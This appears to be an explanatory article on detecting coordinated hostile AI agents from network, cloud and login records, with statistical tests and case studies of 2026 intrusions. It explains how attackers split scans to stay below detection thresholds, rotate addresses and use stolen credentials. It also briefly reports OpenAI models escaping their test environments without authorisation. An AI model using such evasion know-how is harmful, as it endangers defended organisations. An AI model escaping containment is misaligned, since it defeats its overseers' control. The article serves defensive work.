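# Detecting Unidentified Groups of Hostile AI Agents by Their Behaviour

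## What defenders are looking for and where it shows

In behavioural detection of hostile AI agents, a branch of computer security, defenders try to recognise an attack from what the attacking programs do, because nothing else about those programs gives them away. The need is recent. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers increasingly deploy software in which several AI agents work together with little supervision, rather than just typing requests into a chatbot.

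### Agents, frameworks and swarms

A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an AI agent when surrounding software sends it a prompt, carries out the action it chooses, returns the result and repeats, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes. This software is the agent framework, which many researchers call a harness. It supplies tools, memory and tasks, and it may run several agents together. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists starting subagents and handing work between them among a framework's ordinary functions.

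One such framework is ARTEX, open-source software for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). Criminals use it to attack systems without permission. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November 2026. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* notes that users can direct it in ordinary language.

A swarm is several AI agents coordinating towards one goal. Fetterman (2026), in *The Great Escape*, written for Cisco's threat research group Talos, sets no minimum number of agents and adds that a swarm can be hard to predict even when each agent is easy to explain. Fetterman analyses a swarm of OpenAI models in training and evaluation that, from June 2026, got out of their closed test environments and reached outside websites and databases without the company's authorisation. This was not an attack. The models left a public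 trail because they used public internet services as makeshift infrastructure. Attackers mostly build their own infrastructure, so their swarms leave less to find.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) shows the loop clearly in an experiment that had four models each attack the same deliberately weak server 100 times. A software framework sent the model the server's address and an instruction to begin. The model replied with some reasoning, one command and the name of the stage it was in. The framework ran the command and returned the output with a prompt for the next step. The server ignored pings, so a scan that relied on them came back empty, and the model had to choose another kind of scan. Later, it might find a file store open to anonymous visitors, with a file of passwords inside. Two of the four models then tried those passwords on the server's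 remote login service, in 57 and 49 of their 100 runs, though no instruction had suggested it. The framework prompted the models to continue when they stalled, and the models were small or old by late-2026 standards, so the runs illustrate the loop better than they measure today's attackers.

### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions go through recognisable stages. First, the attacker finds out which systems, services, accounts and weaknesses exist (reconnaissance). The attacker then gets in through a software flaw or a stolen password, collects more passwords and permissions, and moves from the first machine to others. Finally, the attacker takes data or credentials out of the systems (extraction) or does damage. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use worldwide, divides the sequence more finely.

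Not every intrusion has every stage. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI systems that escape human control, points out that a system with legitimate access to an organisation's tools skips reconnaissance and entry. A defender who monitors only for entry will therefore miss it.

### What "unknown" means

An agent is unknown to a defender when it declares no identity, its address is not on a list of bad addresses, and it matches no stored attack signature. AI agents, including harmless ones, normally declare no identity. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that agents mostly operate without lasting, verifiable identifiers, and that defenders often cannot tell their traffic from that of other anonymous software. They propose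 such identifiers, but expect that agents running on attackers' own models will usually lack them.

Defenders usually don't know which model and framework are behind an attack either. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes the defender as "blind", able to see the requests and commands that reach the target but not the agent's messages or internal state. In one campaign, investigators at Palo Alto Networks identified the model and framework, but only because the attacker had left session logs and configuration files exposed.

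None of this makes an unknown agent hostile. An employee's unregistered coding assistant fits the description just as well.

### Signatures, anomalies and behaviour

Signature detection compares activity with known traces of attacks, such as the fingerprint of a malicious file, an internet address, a domain name or a pattern of bytes. It is precise and takes little computation, but it works only if somebody has seen the attack before and the attack looks the same the second time. Agents make both conditions less likely to hold. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google documented in 2025, which contains a prompt for a language model to rewrite the program's whole source code every hour.

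Anomaly detection compares activity with a baseline of normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it can flag an attack that no one has seen before. Its weakness is that unusual activity is common on networks and mostly harmless. A security engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues said of years of trying anomaly detection, "we never really succeeded at that", and had found signatures written by people more effective.

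Behavioural detection lies between the two. The defender describes a kind of hostile conduct and looks for activity that fits, whatever tool or address produces it. Bollinger and colleagues give the example of a backup. Copying data during business hours is routine, but the same authorised copy deserves an alert if it is made at three in the morning to a server outside the organisation. Defenders can write such a rule without having seen the particular program before, but they need a good idea of what attackers do.

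*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tested detectors on office computers with twelve AI agents and nine harmless workloads. The signature detector found none of the agents, since none belonged to a known product. Two sets of behavioural rules caught nine and ten of the agents, but each also flagged four harmless workloads, including an ordinary software installation. Another detector made no mistakes, because it also identified the remote service that each program contacted. The victim of an outside attack will usually lack that information, since the attacker's agent contacts its model from the attacker's own machine. The test had only twenty-one cases and covered unapproved office agents rather than attackers.

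### Where the traces appear

The records a defender holds determine what the defender can recognise. A log shows sources, which are single actors such as an address, an account, a credential or a session. It does not show the operation, which is all the activity that serves one attacker's goal, however many sources it comes from.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network flows | Which addresses exchanged traffic, when and how much | The content of encrypted traffic; the program or person behind an address |
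| Web server logs | Each request, with its time, address, page and outcome | Requests from the same operation to other sites |
| Cloud audit logs | Which account or key called which function, and whether the call succeeded | Whether the rightful owner held the key; often the reading of single files, unless the customer turns that logging on |
| Endpoint records | Programs, commands and file access on one machine | Machines without monitoring software, including the attacker's |
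| Model provider's logs | Prompts, replies and requests to use tools | Models on the attacker's own hardware; work sent to other providers |

The model provider can see the most, because the attacker's instructions are in the prompts, but its view is also the easiest for an attacker to avoid. Bollinger and colleagues say that an agent running a downloaded model entirely on its operator's own hardware leaves almost no outside traces of its own workings. The victim's servers still record whatever the agent does to them.

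Network flows are more useful when the agent runs inside the victim's network and calls a model elsewhere. LAMEHUG, malware that Russian state-sponsored attackers used against Ukrainian targets in 2025, queried an outside language model during the attack to get its commands. Such calls go to a small number of known providers. One of Bollinger's interviewees rated watching for these calls as the most reliable method available, but developers' permitted tools make the same calls all day.

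Endpoint records show individual actions in the most detail. Kernel-level monitoring captures file access and program launches, and Bollinger and colleagues note that it keeps working even if an agent tampers with its own logs.

### Three signs

The framework can run agents in parallel, which leads to simultaneous reconnaissance. Surveying a network is easy to divide, since one agent can examine the web servers while another tries the file stores. Fetterman cites an OpenAI researcher's rough estimate that four agents may finish a job in half the time at twice the cost. An attacker who fears discovery may well pay that. The defender then sees several sources exploring different parts of the same network within the same short period.

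Agents can extract data at machine speed because no person has to read a directory listing or type a command between steps. The model still needs time to produce each reply, so the activity tends to come in bursts with pauses between them. Fetterman expects this rhythm to carry over from the OpenAI swarm to attackers' frameworks. But all three experts whom Bollinger and colleagues consulted on behavioural signs doubted timing as a main indicator, because attackers have long randomised their delays and an agent could work only during office hours. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that an agent could sort stolen data in place and send out only the valuable part, which leaves no large transfer to notice.

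The third sign, repeated changes of tactic, comes from the agent's loop. A conventional worm runs the same routine on every machine, so one patch can stop all its copies. When an agent's command fails, the result goes back to the model, which takes it into account in the next command. One change is weak evidence of an agent, because a human intruder blocked by a firewall also tries something else, and Bollinger's experts saw almost no difference between how people and agents respond to a single block. The useful evidence is a series of changes in which the intruder replaces each blocked method with a new one aimed at the same goal.

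Permitted software can also produce each of these signs. A security scanner explores in parallel and a backup copies data quickly, so false alarms are a constant problem with this approach.

### What detection has to answer, and why it is hard

Mittelsteadt and colleagues list six questions that a detection system should eventually answer:

1. Which activity comes from agents, and which do people direct?
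2. Is the agent staying within its authorised limits?
3. Is its behaviour malicious?
4. What methods does the attack use, and which models and other components run it?
5. Is the incident isolated, or part of a coordinated campaign?
6. Who is responsible, and on whose authority does the agent act?

The three signs mainly help defenders judge whether activity is agentic, whether it is malicious and whether separate incidents belong together. They are of very little help in identifying who is responsible.

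Some practitioners would not try to determine whether an attacker is an AI agent or a person. One of Bollinger's interviewees called it "futile" to look for technical differences between the two, and recommended treating agents as human attackers. Another said that security teams do not record whether an attack involved AI, because the answer does not help them stop it. That is reasonable during a breach, but the answer does affect what the defender should expect next. Without such records, researchers also have little real-world data on which to test any behavioural sign.

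The IAPS report gives three reasons to expect difficulty. One is that agents may vary their behaviour so much that no pattern recurs often enough for defenders to learn it. This is more a forecast than a finding, and Erdem's runs only partly support it. Against one unchanging server, GPT-4o-mini produced 98 different attack strategies in 100 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite produced 48. Yet across all four models, the first successful break-in typically came at the fourth to sixth step, about 15 to 30 seconds in. Because the pace hardly varied even though the strategies did, there is reason to measure pace and the overall shape of an attack instead of fixed sequences of commands.

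Attackers can also split an operation between models, vendors and platforms, so that no single company sees enough of it to detect it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models sharing the work of writing malicious code succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 3% for models working alone. Anthropic uncovered the campaign it disclosed in November 2025 largely because the attackers ran it through Anthropic's own product. Splitting an operation probably makes detection harder for model providers than for targets, because the commands still arrive at the victim's machine whichever model chose them.

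Scale is the remaining difficulty. Automation used to multiply simple attacks such as phishing, while attacks that needed judgement also needed scarce skilled people. With agents, the limit on those attacks becomes computing power. Palo Alto Networks already reports attackers running reconnaissance and entry attempts against hundreds of targets in parallel. Security teams cope with their alerts by saving careful investigation for the few sophisticated attacks, which stops working if such attacks become common. Most of the bodies through which organisations share warnings serve a single industry or country. If the same swarm attacked a bank, a hospital and a water utility in the same hour, they would probably report it through three separate channels.

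## Detecting reconnaissance by many agents at once

An intruder who does not know a network has to guess where its servers are, and many of the guesses fail. Ordinary users rarely guess, because they click a link or type a name that leads to a working server. Defenders have used this difference for more than twenty years to catch single sources that scan a network. The method does not directly apply to several agents working together, but it shows why an attacker benefits from dividing the work, since each agent then makes fewer failed guesses.

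### One source

Early scan detectors counted contacts within a time window. Snort, a common intrusion detector, by default flagged any source that tried five addresses within 60 seconds, so it missed slightly slower scanners and flagged busy web crawlers. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) proposed the threshold random walk, a test that depends only on whether each contact succeeds, so slowing down does not by itself defeat it.

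It is a sequential test, which means it adds up evidence event by event and stops when there is enough to decide. An event is a source's first contact with an address. The contact succeeds if a server accepts the connection, and fails if the server refuses or nothing answers. Jung and colleagues assumed that a contact fails with probability 0.2 if the source is harmless and 0.8 if it is a scanner.

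For each source, the test tracks a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the source's record is if it is a scanner than if it is harmless. The ratio starts at 1. A failure is 4 times as probable from a scanner (0.8/0.2), so it multiplies the ratio by 4. A success is a quarter as probable (0.2/0.8), so it divides the ratio by 4. If a source fails twice, succeeds once and then fails three times, its ratio goes 4, 16, 4, 16, 64, 256.

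The stopping points follow from the error rates the defender will accept. If the defender wants to catch 99% of scanners and wrongly flag 1% of harmless sources, the test raises an alarm once the ratio reaches 0.99/0.01 = 99. Every record that ends in an alarm is then at least 99 times as probable from a scanner as from a harmless source. Summed over all such records, the chance of flagging a scanner must be at least 99 times the chance of flagging a harmless source. Since the chance of flagging a scanner cannot exceed 1, the false positive rate cannot exceed 1/99, or about 1.01%. Similar reasoning gives a lower threshold of 0.01/0.99, about 0.0101, at which the test clears the source.

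Three more failures than successes bring the ratio to 64, which is below the alarm threshold of 99. Four bring it to 256 and set off the alarm. Four more successes than failures bring it to 1/256 and clear the source. Because the ratio jumps from 64 to 256, the test is stricter than designed and, under its own assumptions, flags only one harmless source in 257. This also makes it slower. Jung and colleagues' approximate formula gives an average of 5.4 contacts to catch a scanner, but the exact average for these steps is about 6.6.

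The odds that a source is hostile depend on the base rate as well as the ratio. If one source in a thousand is a scanner, a source with a ratio of 256 is still harmless about four times out of five.

### The test on real traffic

Jung and colleagues ran the test on a day of connection records from each of two research institutes. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory about 4% of the addresses were in use, and at the International Computer Science Institute 42%. They compared it with Snort and with Bro, the detector that both institutes already used, which flagged a source after 20 different addresses. The results for the Berkeley laboratory were:

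| Detector | Scanners caught | Flagged sources that were scanners | Average addresses tried before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold random walk | 96% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 15% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 13% | 62% | 14.1 |

The test needed fewer contacts to detect scanners than the model predicts because real scanners hardly ever found anything. There is some reason to doubt the percentages, though, because nobody had an independent list of the day's scanners. Jung and colleagues instead counted a source as a probable scanner if more than about 80% of the addresses it tried did not respond properly. They then tested a detector that looks for the same property, and they admit the argument is "nearly circular". The results show that the test quickly classifies sources as a whole day's record would, but they are weaker evidence that all the sources counted as scanners were hostile.

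At the Berkeley laboratory, the test flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless sources, and 29 of those were web crawlers or proxies (machines that pass on requests for many users). Crawlers follow dead links, so their connection attempts fail more often than people's do. An authorised security scanner would also set off the alarm. Correct detections could also be too numerous to block. Over the full data for that day, the test flagged nearly 14,000 sources, compared with 122 for Bro, and the laboratory's blocking system could not handle thousands of new blocks a day.

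How well the test works depends on the gap between the two failure rates, which varies from network to network. If a scanner's contacts succeed 40% of the time instead of 20%, the number needed to catch it rises from about 5.4 to 11.8. In an office network where nearly every address belongs to a working machine, even blind guesses mostly succeed. The gap can also narrow because legitimate users fail more often. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) re-examines the test because hosts and services in many networks now come and go, so a legitimate user may fail to reach a server that was there yesterday.

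An AI agent is probably easiest to catch at the start, because it reads the result of every failed probe and should stop guessing once it has found the live servers. The test assumes that each contact's outcome is independent of the others, which isn't true for such an agent. However, Jung and colleagues point out that runs of similar outcomes tend to produce a verdict sooner, so a run of early failures would set off the alarm before the agent had learned much.

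### Several sources: coverage and overlap

The test cannot classify a source that contacts fewer than four addresses, and of the 190,928 outside sources that contacted the Berkeley laboratory in a day, only about 16,900 tried four or more. Three failures raise a source's ratio only to 64, which is below the alarm threshold, so an operation that gives each source three addresses can examine any number of addresses in total without triggering the alarm.

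Jung and colleagues left such distributed scans out of their work, but suggested that a later method might combine sources whose ratios all favour scanning. Multiplying the ratios of eight sources that each have a ratio of 64 gives about 2.8 × 10^14. This is weak evidence if the defender chose the sources for their failures, because eight unlucky users picked from a large crowd in the same way would produce the same number. The defender needs some other reason to group the sources.

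Carrie Gates's *Coordinated Scan Detection* (2009) starts from the attacker's goal, which is to learn which hosts and ports are active on a network (a port is a numbered entrance for one service, such as web pages or remote login). An attacker who divides this job sensibly gives each source different targets, because probing a target twice reveals nothing new. The defender therefore looks for a group of sources with high coverage, meaning that together they have probed much of the network, and low overlap, meaning that few targets were probed by more than one source. This is a variant of the set covering problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain everything. Solving it exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of sources grows, so detectors use approximations. Gates's algorithm is designed to detect sweeps of a continuous block of addresses, whether the sources probe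 one port or several.

This evidence can be strong. In one example, eight sources each probe 10 of a network's 100 hosts, and no two probe the same host. If every source had picked its hosts at random, the second would have had a 33% chance of avoiding the first one's choices. The third would have had a 9.5% chance of picking all its hosts from the remaining 80, and so on down to the eighth, which would have had only 30 hosts left. Multiplying these chances gives the last column below.

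| Sources | Hosts covered with no overlap | Average covered if choices are random | Chance of no overlap if choices are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 33% |
| 3 | 30 | 27 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 40 | 34 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 50 | 41 | 3 in a million |
| 8 | 80 | 57 | 1.6 in 10^19 |

Two sources can easily avoid each other by chance, but eight are very unlikely to. The calculation does not use failed contacts, so it still works on a crowded network where most probes succeed.

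But the probability of 1.6 in 10^19 applies only if the defender chose those eight sources beforehand. A detector searches through every possible group. If a day's log contains 1,000 sources that each chose 10 hosts at random, there are about 2.4 × 10^19 ways to pick eight of them, and around four of those groups will have no overlap by chance. Searching only among sources active at the same time removes most of this problem. If only 20 of the sources were active in the same ten minutes, there are 125,970 groups of eight, and the chance that any of them has no overlap is about 2 in 10^14. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the reconnaissance being simultaneous, and the same lack of overlap would be much less remarkable if attackers spread their sources over a week.

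Random choice is also a poor model of ordinary traffic. People mostly use the main website and the mail server and never visit most of the other machines, so their overlap is much higher than the table assumes. If human visitors were the only alternative explanation, no overlap would be even stronger evidence of coordination. But well-organised software overlaps less than random choice would. A large crawler divides the addresses it visits among many machines so that none repeats another's work, and a company may give each building its own monitoring server. For programs like these the chance of no overlap is close to 1, the same as for a careful attacker, so the likelihood ratio between the two is about 1. Low overlap can therefore show that sources are working together, but not whether they are hostile.

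An obvious fix is to use each host's actual popularity instead of assuming that all hosts are equally likely to be contacted. Jung and colleagues describe an earlier detector that did this, but it could mistake a legitimate user for a scanner if that user connected to a rarely visited personal machine.

A defender applying the idea to AI agents also has to decide what counts as the same target. Suppose one agent tries the login pages of ten servers while another lists the functions that the same servers offer to other programs. If the defender compares only which hosts they contacted, the agents overlap completely and look like two visitors with similar interests, but they don't overlap at all once the type of request is included. Agents that specialise by technique will show up only in this finer comparison, which needs more data and produces more patterns by chance.

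### The intrusion into Taiwanese government systems

In July 2026 an attacker used agents that divided their work in both ways against a government that the *Financial Times* identified as Taiwan's. The Israeli firm Dream reported the operation on 12 August without naming the government. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* dates the activity to 1–4 July and counts twelve waves of attack. The attacker combined two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, to run up to eight sub-agents in parallel in each wave. The sub-agents started from a single web portal and mapped 21 connected systems. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, each sub-agent had its own target or technique. *Farming The Mainframe* (Exploring ChatGPT, 2026) adds that what the agents learned fed into later waves. Overlap may therefore have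 been low within a wave and higher across the four days, as new agents returned to systems that earlier ones had found promising.

CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream discovered the operation through an online archive of 160 megabytes and nearly 1,400 files. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) quotes Dream's description of the archive as the agents' "complete operational workspace" and reports that Dream declined to share the data, so outsiders cannot check it. The archive records the operation from the attacker's side and did not come from watching a network. It is therefore good evidence of how the attacker assigned the work, but much poorer evidence of what the agencies' own logs contained.

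The counts should be treated with more caution than the division of labour. Cardiet (2026), in *Five AI attacks. The same three blind spots*, notes that they come from the framework's own reports, and that Dream's spokesperson told *CSO Online* that the research had found no evidence of a confirmed breach of the entity's systems. That is hard to reconcile with Dream's published claim of "confirmed, real-world compromises". Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has confirmed part of the account, saying that overseas hackers attacked government agencies in July with a mixture of manual work and AI agents such as OpenClaw. ChinaTechNews' *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) describes the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies, but the ministry's mention of manual work suggests that this is overstated, and Dream's own term was "near-autonomous".

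Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry's monitoring unit detected the attacks in July and that the first official alerts went out on 20 July. If Dream's dates are right, that was sixteen days after the last of the four days of activity it documented.

A test based on failed connections would have done badly in the mapping phase, because the agents did not have to guess where anything was. The framework downloaded the code that the portal sends to every visitor's browser. Cardiet writes that it extracted the addresses of further services, the login system's configuration and two signing keys from this code. Tenable adds that the agents followed a link in the code to a public documentation site, where they found the guide to the national single sign-on system, which lets a user log in once and reach many services. If a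 source then contacts four of the listed servers and all four answer, its ratio falls to 1/256 and the test classifies it as harmless. Verdicts are final in the 2004 procedure, so the source could then scan freely. Restarting the test at intervals would fix this but would cause more false alarms.

Tenable says the agents guessed passwords built from employee identifiers, and many of these guesses must have failed. But a server accepts a connection before it rejects a password, so these failures appear only in the login records. A defender can run the same sequential test on failed logins, with different probabilities, and it would probably have worked better here.

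Later the agents turned to government technology suppliers, a nuclear safety agency, a government email system and at least seven energy companies. CyberScoop quotes Dream as saying that the agents scanned all of these in parallel for misconfigured systems and exposed administration pages. This comes closest to the pattern that coordinated-scan detection looks for, because such searches involve many wrong guesses and the targets could easily be divided among the agents. However, the scanning was spread over about a dozen organisations, and each could see only the part aimed at its own systems.

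If eight sub-agents all run on one machine and share its internet address, the victim's log shows them as a single busy source. Coverage and overlap then add nothing, and the simpler test for one source can use all the agents' failures. The problem Gates set out to solve arises only if the attacker gives the agents separate addresses or accounts.

### Work divided in advance

Attackers can also divide their targets in advance. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147 Chinese-speaking adversary integrates agentic AI into post-compromise operations* describes a criminal group that breaks into web servers to manipulate search results and steal data. Talos found a list of about 170,000 web addresses in a directory the group had left open to the public on its server. The group had split the list into 17 files of about 10,000 addresses each, apparently because scanning the whole list at once took too long. Talos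 also saw the group use PentestGPT, an AI framework for penetration testing, to scan and attack web servers. Talos does not report that each file went to a separate agent.

If each of the 17 sources took a separate part of the target list, their targets would not overlap, and almost no victim could have noticed the group. The list covered sites in many countries, and the owner of one site would see only one visitor from the operation, with no others to compare it to. A hosting company or delivery network that carries traffic for thousands of sites would have a better chance of noticing, because it could see 17 sources moving through separate parts of its customer list at the same time.

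Such a division is weak evidence of AI, because anyone can split a text file with a single command, and attackers were spreading scans over many addresses long before language models existed. A defender who finds high coverage and low overlap can reasonably treat the sources as one operation, but needs other signs to decide whether agents are running it.

### What the sign misses

Much reconnaissance sends no traffic to the target's network. When the agents in the Taiwan case read the sign-on guide, their requests went to the company that hosted the documentation, so any trace would be in that company's logs. Attackers can also learn which servers an organisation runs from public registers of website certificates and from search engines that index exposed devices. They can map the whole network this way before sending it any traffic. Tenable and Cardiet both advise organisations to check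 what their public pages and code reveal. Such checks reduce the problem but do not help to detect attackers.

Agents with valid credentials are even harder to detect. Cardiet reports that 84 of the 85 accounts that the agents cracked in the Taiwan case also gave access to another internal system through single sign-on, and that every step appeared in the logs as a successful login. An agent with an employee's account can get a list of servers from the network's directory and connect to each by name, so its contacts fail about as rarely as the employee's. When the two failure rates are equal, each contact multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1, and the test can't distinguish the agent from the employee however long it runs.

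The defender can use the same arithmetic to test whether an account is contacting systems it has never used before, rather than whether its contacts fail. Suppose 5% of an ordinary employee's contacts are with systems new to that account, compared with 60% for an agent exploring with a stolen one. Each new system then multiplies the ratio by 12, and two in a row bring it to 144, past the threshold of 99. Unlike the 2004 failure rates, these percentages are only illustrative, and each organisation would have to measure its own. Tenable recommends looking for a similar sign, the parallel scanning of several connected systems within minutes of a first compromise. The test would also flag some harmless accounts, such as those of new employees or of people taking over a colleague's work for a week, because the systems are new to them.

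## Detecting extraction at machine speed

An agent that logs in with a stolen credential can look ordinary until it starts taking data. The logs then record times and quantities that the defender can compare with the credential's normal activity. On 10 May 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion in enough detail to show which comparisons would have caught it.

### The intrusion of 10 May 2026

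The attacker got in through marimo, open-source software for notebooks (documents that combine program code with its results). The Hacker News explains that versions up to 0.20.4 let anyone who could reach a notebook over the internet run commands on its machine without logging in. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, gives Sysdig's timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | First connection to the notebook's terminal |
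| 18:24:14 | Attacker starts searching the machine's files for passwords and keys |
| 19:26:31 | First call to Amazon Web Services (AWS) with a stolen key |
| 19:26:52 | First request to AWS's store of secrets for a login key |
| 19:30:30 | First login to an internal gateway server with that key |
| 19:32:23 | Last command to copy the database |

The attacker found two cloud credentials on the machine running the notebook and used them through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' small programs at many sites around the world, so the requests came from changing addresses. Within 22 seconds, 11 addresses sent 12 requests for secrets. The requests returned a private key for SSH, the standard system for logging in to a remote machine.

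The key gave access to a bastion, a server through which administrators reach machines on the internal network. In 113 seconds the attacker opened eight SSH sessions there from six IP addresses and ran one block of commands in each session. One block found a database password in a file. Three later blocks, all within 30 seconds, used the password to list the tables of an internal database and copy their contents.

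Clark's text doesn't always match this timeline. It says the whole attack took under an hour, but the timeline runs for 68 minutes, and The Hacker News reports "a little over an hour". It also says four minutes passed between the search for credentials and the first AWS call. In the timeline, that gap is 62 minutes, and four minutes is the time from the first AWS call to the first SSH login. The timeline is probably more reliable, since its entries are timed to the second and agree with each other.

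### Sysdig's case for an AI agent

Clark takes it as obvious that software ran the attack. The open question is whether someone wrote the commands in advance or a language model composed them during the intrusion. Clark gives four arguments that a model composed them, at least after the initial break-in.

The attacker didn't know what the database was for, since nothing on the bastion identified the application behind it. The attacker asked for a list of the tables and eight seconds later began copying them, starting with one called "credential" and then six whose names mostly match those in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. Langflow has no "credential" table, so Clark infers that a model was guessing from general knowledge. But whoever or whatever chose the command could have read the name in the list, so the episode is better evidence of a choice made after seeing a result than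 of a guess.

One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do". Clark argues that a prepared script would not contain such a remark, and that a person could not have typed it while switching between six addresses "at sub-second cadence". The second argument is weak because Clark also writes that a block arrived every ten seconds, and the blocks with published times started 8 to 22 seconds apart. The address switching does not support the argument either, because Cloudflare's service changes addresses automatically.

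The times do support the narrower claim that nobody typed these commands live, though somebody could have pasted them. The block with the comment is about 270 characters long and started 18 seconds after the one before it. A person would have had to log in again and type 15 characters a second, and a fast typist manages about eight.

Clark's third reason is the form of the commands. They printed a line of dashes between results, cut off some output after 30 or 40 lines, and turned off the page-by-page display that a human reader would want. This suits a model, which receives all the output as one piece of text and can take in only a limited amount. But administrators write scripts with the same features, and Clark accepts that any one of these features could come from a person. The database commands printed in the article also don't discard their error messages, although Clark says that every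 command did.

Finally, the attacker repeatedly used data it had just retrieved. It used the database password 13 seconds after reading it in a file, and it requested a secret by name 20 seconds after AWS returned a list containing that name. Clark concedes that a script with enough code to extract values from text could do this too.

By far the most likely explanation for all this is that a model wrote the commands. A script would have needed code for each of these handovers as well as a stray remark in Chinese, and a person would have had to read, decide and paste every ten or twenty seconds without a mistake. Speed adds little to this argument, since it only rules out live typing. It is less clear whether the model worked alone. Clark suggests that the attacker was moving the stolen keys from one set of tools to another during the long gap before the first AWS call, and a person may well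 have done that.

### Counting per address and per credential

The 12 calls came from 11 addresses, so one address made two calls and the other ten made one each. A rule that flags any address after five requests for secrets in a minute would never have fired. A similar rule would also have failed on the bastion, where no address can have opened more than three of the eight sessions. Lowering the limit to two would catch the calls, but it would also flag a lot of harmless software.

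Every call also had to carry a stolen credential, and an attacker can't replace credentials as easily as addresses. If all the calls used the same key, counting calls per credential would show 12 in 22 seconds.

How surprising this is depends on the credential's normal use. Suppose it normally makes 12 such calls an hour. The average for 22 seconds is then m = 12 × 22/3,600, or about 0.073. If the calls are independent, their number in a window follows the Poisson distribution, so the chance of exactly k calls is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. The chance of 12 calls is about 5 in 10^23, and the chances of 13 or more add almost nothing. A year contains about 1.4 million windows of 22 seconds, so the chance of such a burst in any of them is still about 7 in 10^17. Splitting the calls between the attacker's two keys would not have helped much, because the chance of six calls from one key in 22 seconds is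 about 2 in 10^10.

These numbers are valid only if the calls are independent, and often they are not. When a company installs a new version of its software, a deployment script may start twelve services that each read their own password from the store, which also produces twelve calls within seconds. If the company deploys once an hour, it matches the assumed average of 12 calls an hour, but a burst of 12 is routine. The formula uses only the average, so it gives the same tiny probability whether the calls normally arrive one by one or all together.

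The baseline therefore has to include the bursts that actually occur. For each credential, the defender can move a window through several months of logs and record how often it contains 5, 10 or 20 calls. The defender can't know that an attack will take 22 seconds, so it makes sense to fix a few window lengths in advance, such as ten seconds, a minute and an hour.

A baseline of this kind supports much weaker claims than the formula does. If a year of logs contains no burst of 12, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate of harmless bursts is below three a year. With 1.4 million windows in the year, that is a chance of at most about 2 in a million per window. This is still good evidence, and an alarm on such a credential deserves attention, but a year of records can't justify a stronger claim. The formula's figure of 5 in 10^23 relies on an assumption about how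 the software behaves.

If the company deploys ten times a day, the log contains about 3,650 harmless bursts a year, and the count alone is useless. The content of the calls may still help. A deployment script usually requests the secrets it needs by name, whereas the attacker in May first asked AWS who owned the key and then requested a list of the store's contents. Clark also calls the 12 requests "redundant", which suggests that several were for the same thing. The number of addresses per credential is also worth recording, because a script on a company's own server would not normally call from 11 addresses in 22 seconds.

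Counting per credential can understate an attacker's activity, because the attacker may hold many credentials. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion that involved eight AWS identities in four accounts over 16 days. A defender who counted each identity separately would see only part of the activity in each count.

### Other measurements of time and volume

The gap between events is the time from one action to the next by the same source or credential. Defenders should keep the individual gaps, not just the average, because ten calls in one second followed by a minute of silence give about the same average gap as one call every six seconds. The five blocks of bastion commands that Clark prints in full started 18, 13, 8 and 22 seconds apart.

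Volume can mean bytes or records per unit of time. Bytes are easy to count from network flows and are a good measure when somebody copies a whole file store. They would have been nearly useless in May, because an SSH key takes up a few kilobytes at most and the attacker cut the first copy of the "credential" table to 40 lines. Counting records works better for such thefts. If a clerk's account opens 60 customer files on a normal day and then reads 6,000 in ten minutes, the number of files is alarming even if the total amount of data is small. Counting records requires a database that logs what each account reads. Any limit on volume will miss an attacker patient enough to stay below it.

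Parallel sessions per credential are sessions open at once under one login. An administrator may have two or three windows open, usually from one place. Clark describes the eight bastion sessions as parallel, but they can't all have run at once, because the database commands needed a password found in an earlier session. If each session closed after a few seconds, a count of open sessions might never have gone above one or two. A count of sessions started in two minutes would have been eight however long each one stayed open.

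The remaining measurement is the delay between obtaining a credential and using it. The May intrusion provides three examples:

| Credential | Earliest time obtained | First used | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key | 18:24:14 | 19:26:31 | 62 minutes |
| SSH key | 19:26:52 | 19:30:30 | 3 minutes 38 seconds |
| Database password | 19:31:40 | 19:31:53 | 13 seconds |

To measure the delay between a password's theft and its use, the defender needs a record of both, and these are usually in different logs. The endpoint record shows a program reading the password file, and the database log shows the login. Matching the two also requires clocks that agree to within a few seconds.

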